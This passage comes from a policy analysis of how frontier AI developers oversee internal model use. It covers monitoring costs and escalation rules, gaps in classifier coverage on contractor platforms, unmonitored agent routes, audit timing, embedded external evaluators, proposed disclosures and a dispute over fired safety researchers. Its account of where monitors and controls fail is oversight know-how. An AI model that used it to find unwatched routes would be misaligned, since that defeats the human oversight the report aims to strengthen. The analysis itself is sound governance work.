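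The rule might not have changed the June decision to let a hacking test continue after an alert. If "false" means the monitor misread the activity, the rule would have required a pause, but if it means the activity has an acceptable explanation, staff could have made the same decision. OpenAI was still working out which behaviours require escalation when it published its report.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company limits the increase by first checking everything with a detector that uses little computing power, then passing only suspicious cases to more demanding systems. This also reduces the number of false alarms that reach people. But a team short of computing power still has a reason to argue that its project doesn't need monitoring.

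Senior managers at both companies showed they could halt large amounts of work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. OpenAI could have used such criteria before restarting its hacking tests in July.

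Anthropic's classifier for tests acts automatically, so it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to stop. The company's offline monitoring still had gaps, and until Anthropic finished its controls on internal use, an employee could mistakenly start an agent on an unmonitored route.

### Internal audit

All these procedures depend on somebody noticing when people stop following them. Many companies give this job to internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such auditors could examine at an AI developer. They could look at the model, for example by checking whether its capability tests and classifiers work, at the surrounding systems, including access, logging and incident response, or at the governance, meaning who makes decisions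 and who can override them.

Auditing the surrounding systems would be the most useful of these when some routes are checked less than others. An audit of Anthropic's biological classifiers might have found them excellent without revealing that they were off on the contractor platforms. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but did not fix a known software flaw before its 2017 data breach.

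Whether an audit catches a gap depends on its timing as well as its subject. Auditors usually review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted about 11 months. An audit at a random point in a yearly cycle would have had a 92% chance of taking place during the gap, compared with 31% in a three-year cycle. Nobody had considered the platforms a risk, so they would probably have been on the slower schedule, if they were on the auditors' list at all.

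Auditors can also respond to an emerging risk with a quick, limited review in six to eight weeks, but that could still be too slow to cover the period when staff use a new model before its announcement. Continuous automated checks would suit fast-changing routes better, though they are expensive to build and also need supervision.

Gomez and colleagues think a company gets the most flexibility from an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. A fully internal team knows the systems and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully external firm looks more independent but needs access to sensitive information, and it may also want to sell the company other services. The paper recommends a waiting period before people from safety teams audit controls they helped design.

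This is a reasonable plan, but nobody has yet shown how much it would reduce the risk at an AI company. The paper compares designs but does not test them. Large banks had internal auditors long before 2012, but that did not prevent JPMorgan's losses that year. An auditor who reports a problem to the board can't make managers act on it, though a written warning makes it harder for the board to claim later that it didn't know.

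Some recent arrangements add outsiders to the companies' own reviews. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that testing only before release is too late, and adds that outsiders need to know whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will send six people for four months, and that they may publicly explain the limits of their work.

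How useful outside evaluators are will depend on what they can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers that level of access to its internal systems. Evaluators who can examine only an agreed list of systems are unlikely to find a route that the company left off the list.

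### What companies could disclose

Most outsiders will never work inside an AI company and have to rely on what it publishes. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about models in internal use, covering capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four, which they think offer a lot of benefit at little cost or risk to companies:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
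- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

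The question about human review is particularly good because the answer has to be a number. The question about safeguards leaves out coverage, so it has the same weakness as the Future of Life Institute's survey. It is also unclear whether the proposal would apply to Anthropic's contractor platforms, because it covers models that do important internal jobs such as generating training data, and people produced much of the data on those platforms by talking to the model.

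The number of people with access would help outsiders judge how much a missing safeguard matters, but it is only among the 15 questions, not the four priorities. The timing of safety tests would also help. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misalignment before giving it to many of its staff, which lets outsiders ask whether one day was enough.

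Public reports could also make companies less willing to look for problems, because they may have to disclose any they find. Charnock and colleagues accept this risk and suggest keeping some reviews confidential. They expect most of the cost to come from building the first inventory of internal models. A company that already had an inventory and a register of exceptions could use them to answer many of the questions.

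### Whether staff can report gaps

Some gaps will come to light only if an employee speaks up, so a dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the three people involved. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

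OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and would continue to bring in outside evaluators.

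The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He believes the stated reasons were a pretext.

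Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. They say that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If that account is complete, an exception without an expiry date caused the problem, and the employee who reported it lost her job.

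Outsiders can't tell whether this account is complete. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and privacy or employment law may limit what it can say. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. METR, which might know what Korbak told its staff, declined to comment to NPR. Both sides may also be partly right. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers may have broken a written rule while following normal practice as they understood it.

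The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. The researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An engineer who finds that a filter is off may have to tell another department or an outside evaluator, and will want to know first whether that is allowed. If colleagues have recently lost their jobs over information they shared, and nobody has explained exactly what they did wrong, saying nothing may seem safer.

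But a company that shares secrets with evaluators must be able to discipline people who mishandle them. Otherwise its leaders may share less. Clear rules would serve both purposes, and the three researchers ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The rules could name the people who can approve a disclosure, require written reasons for a dismissal, and let someone outside the management chain review the dismissal of any employee who had recently reported a safety problem. OpenAI could also compare the number of internal safety reports before and after October. A sharp fall would suggest that the researchers' fear was justified, unless there were also fewer problems to report.
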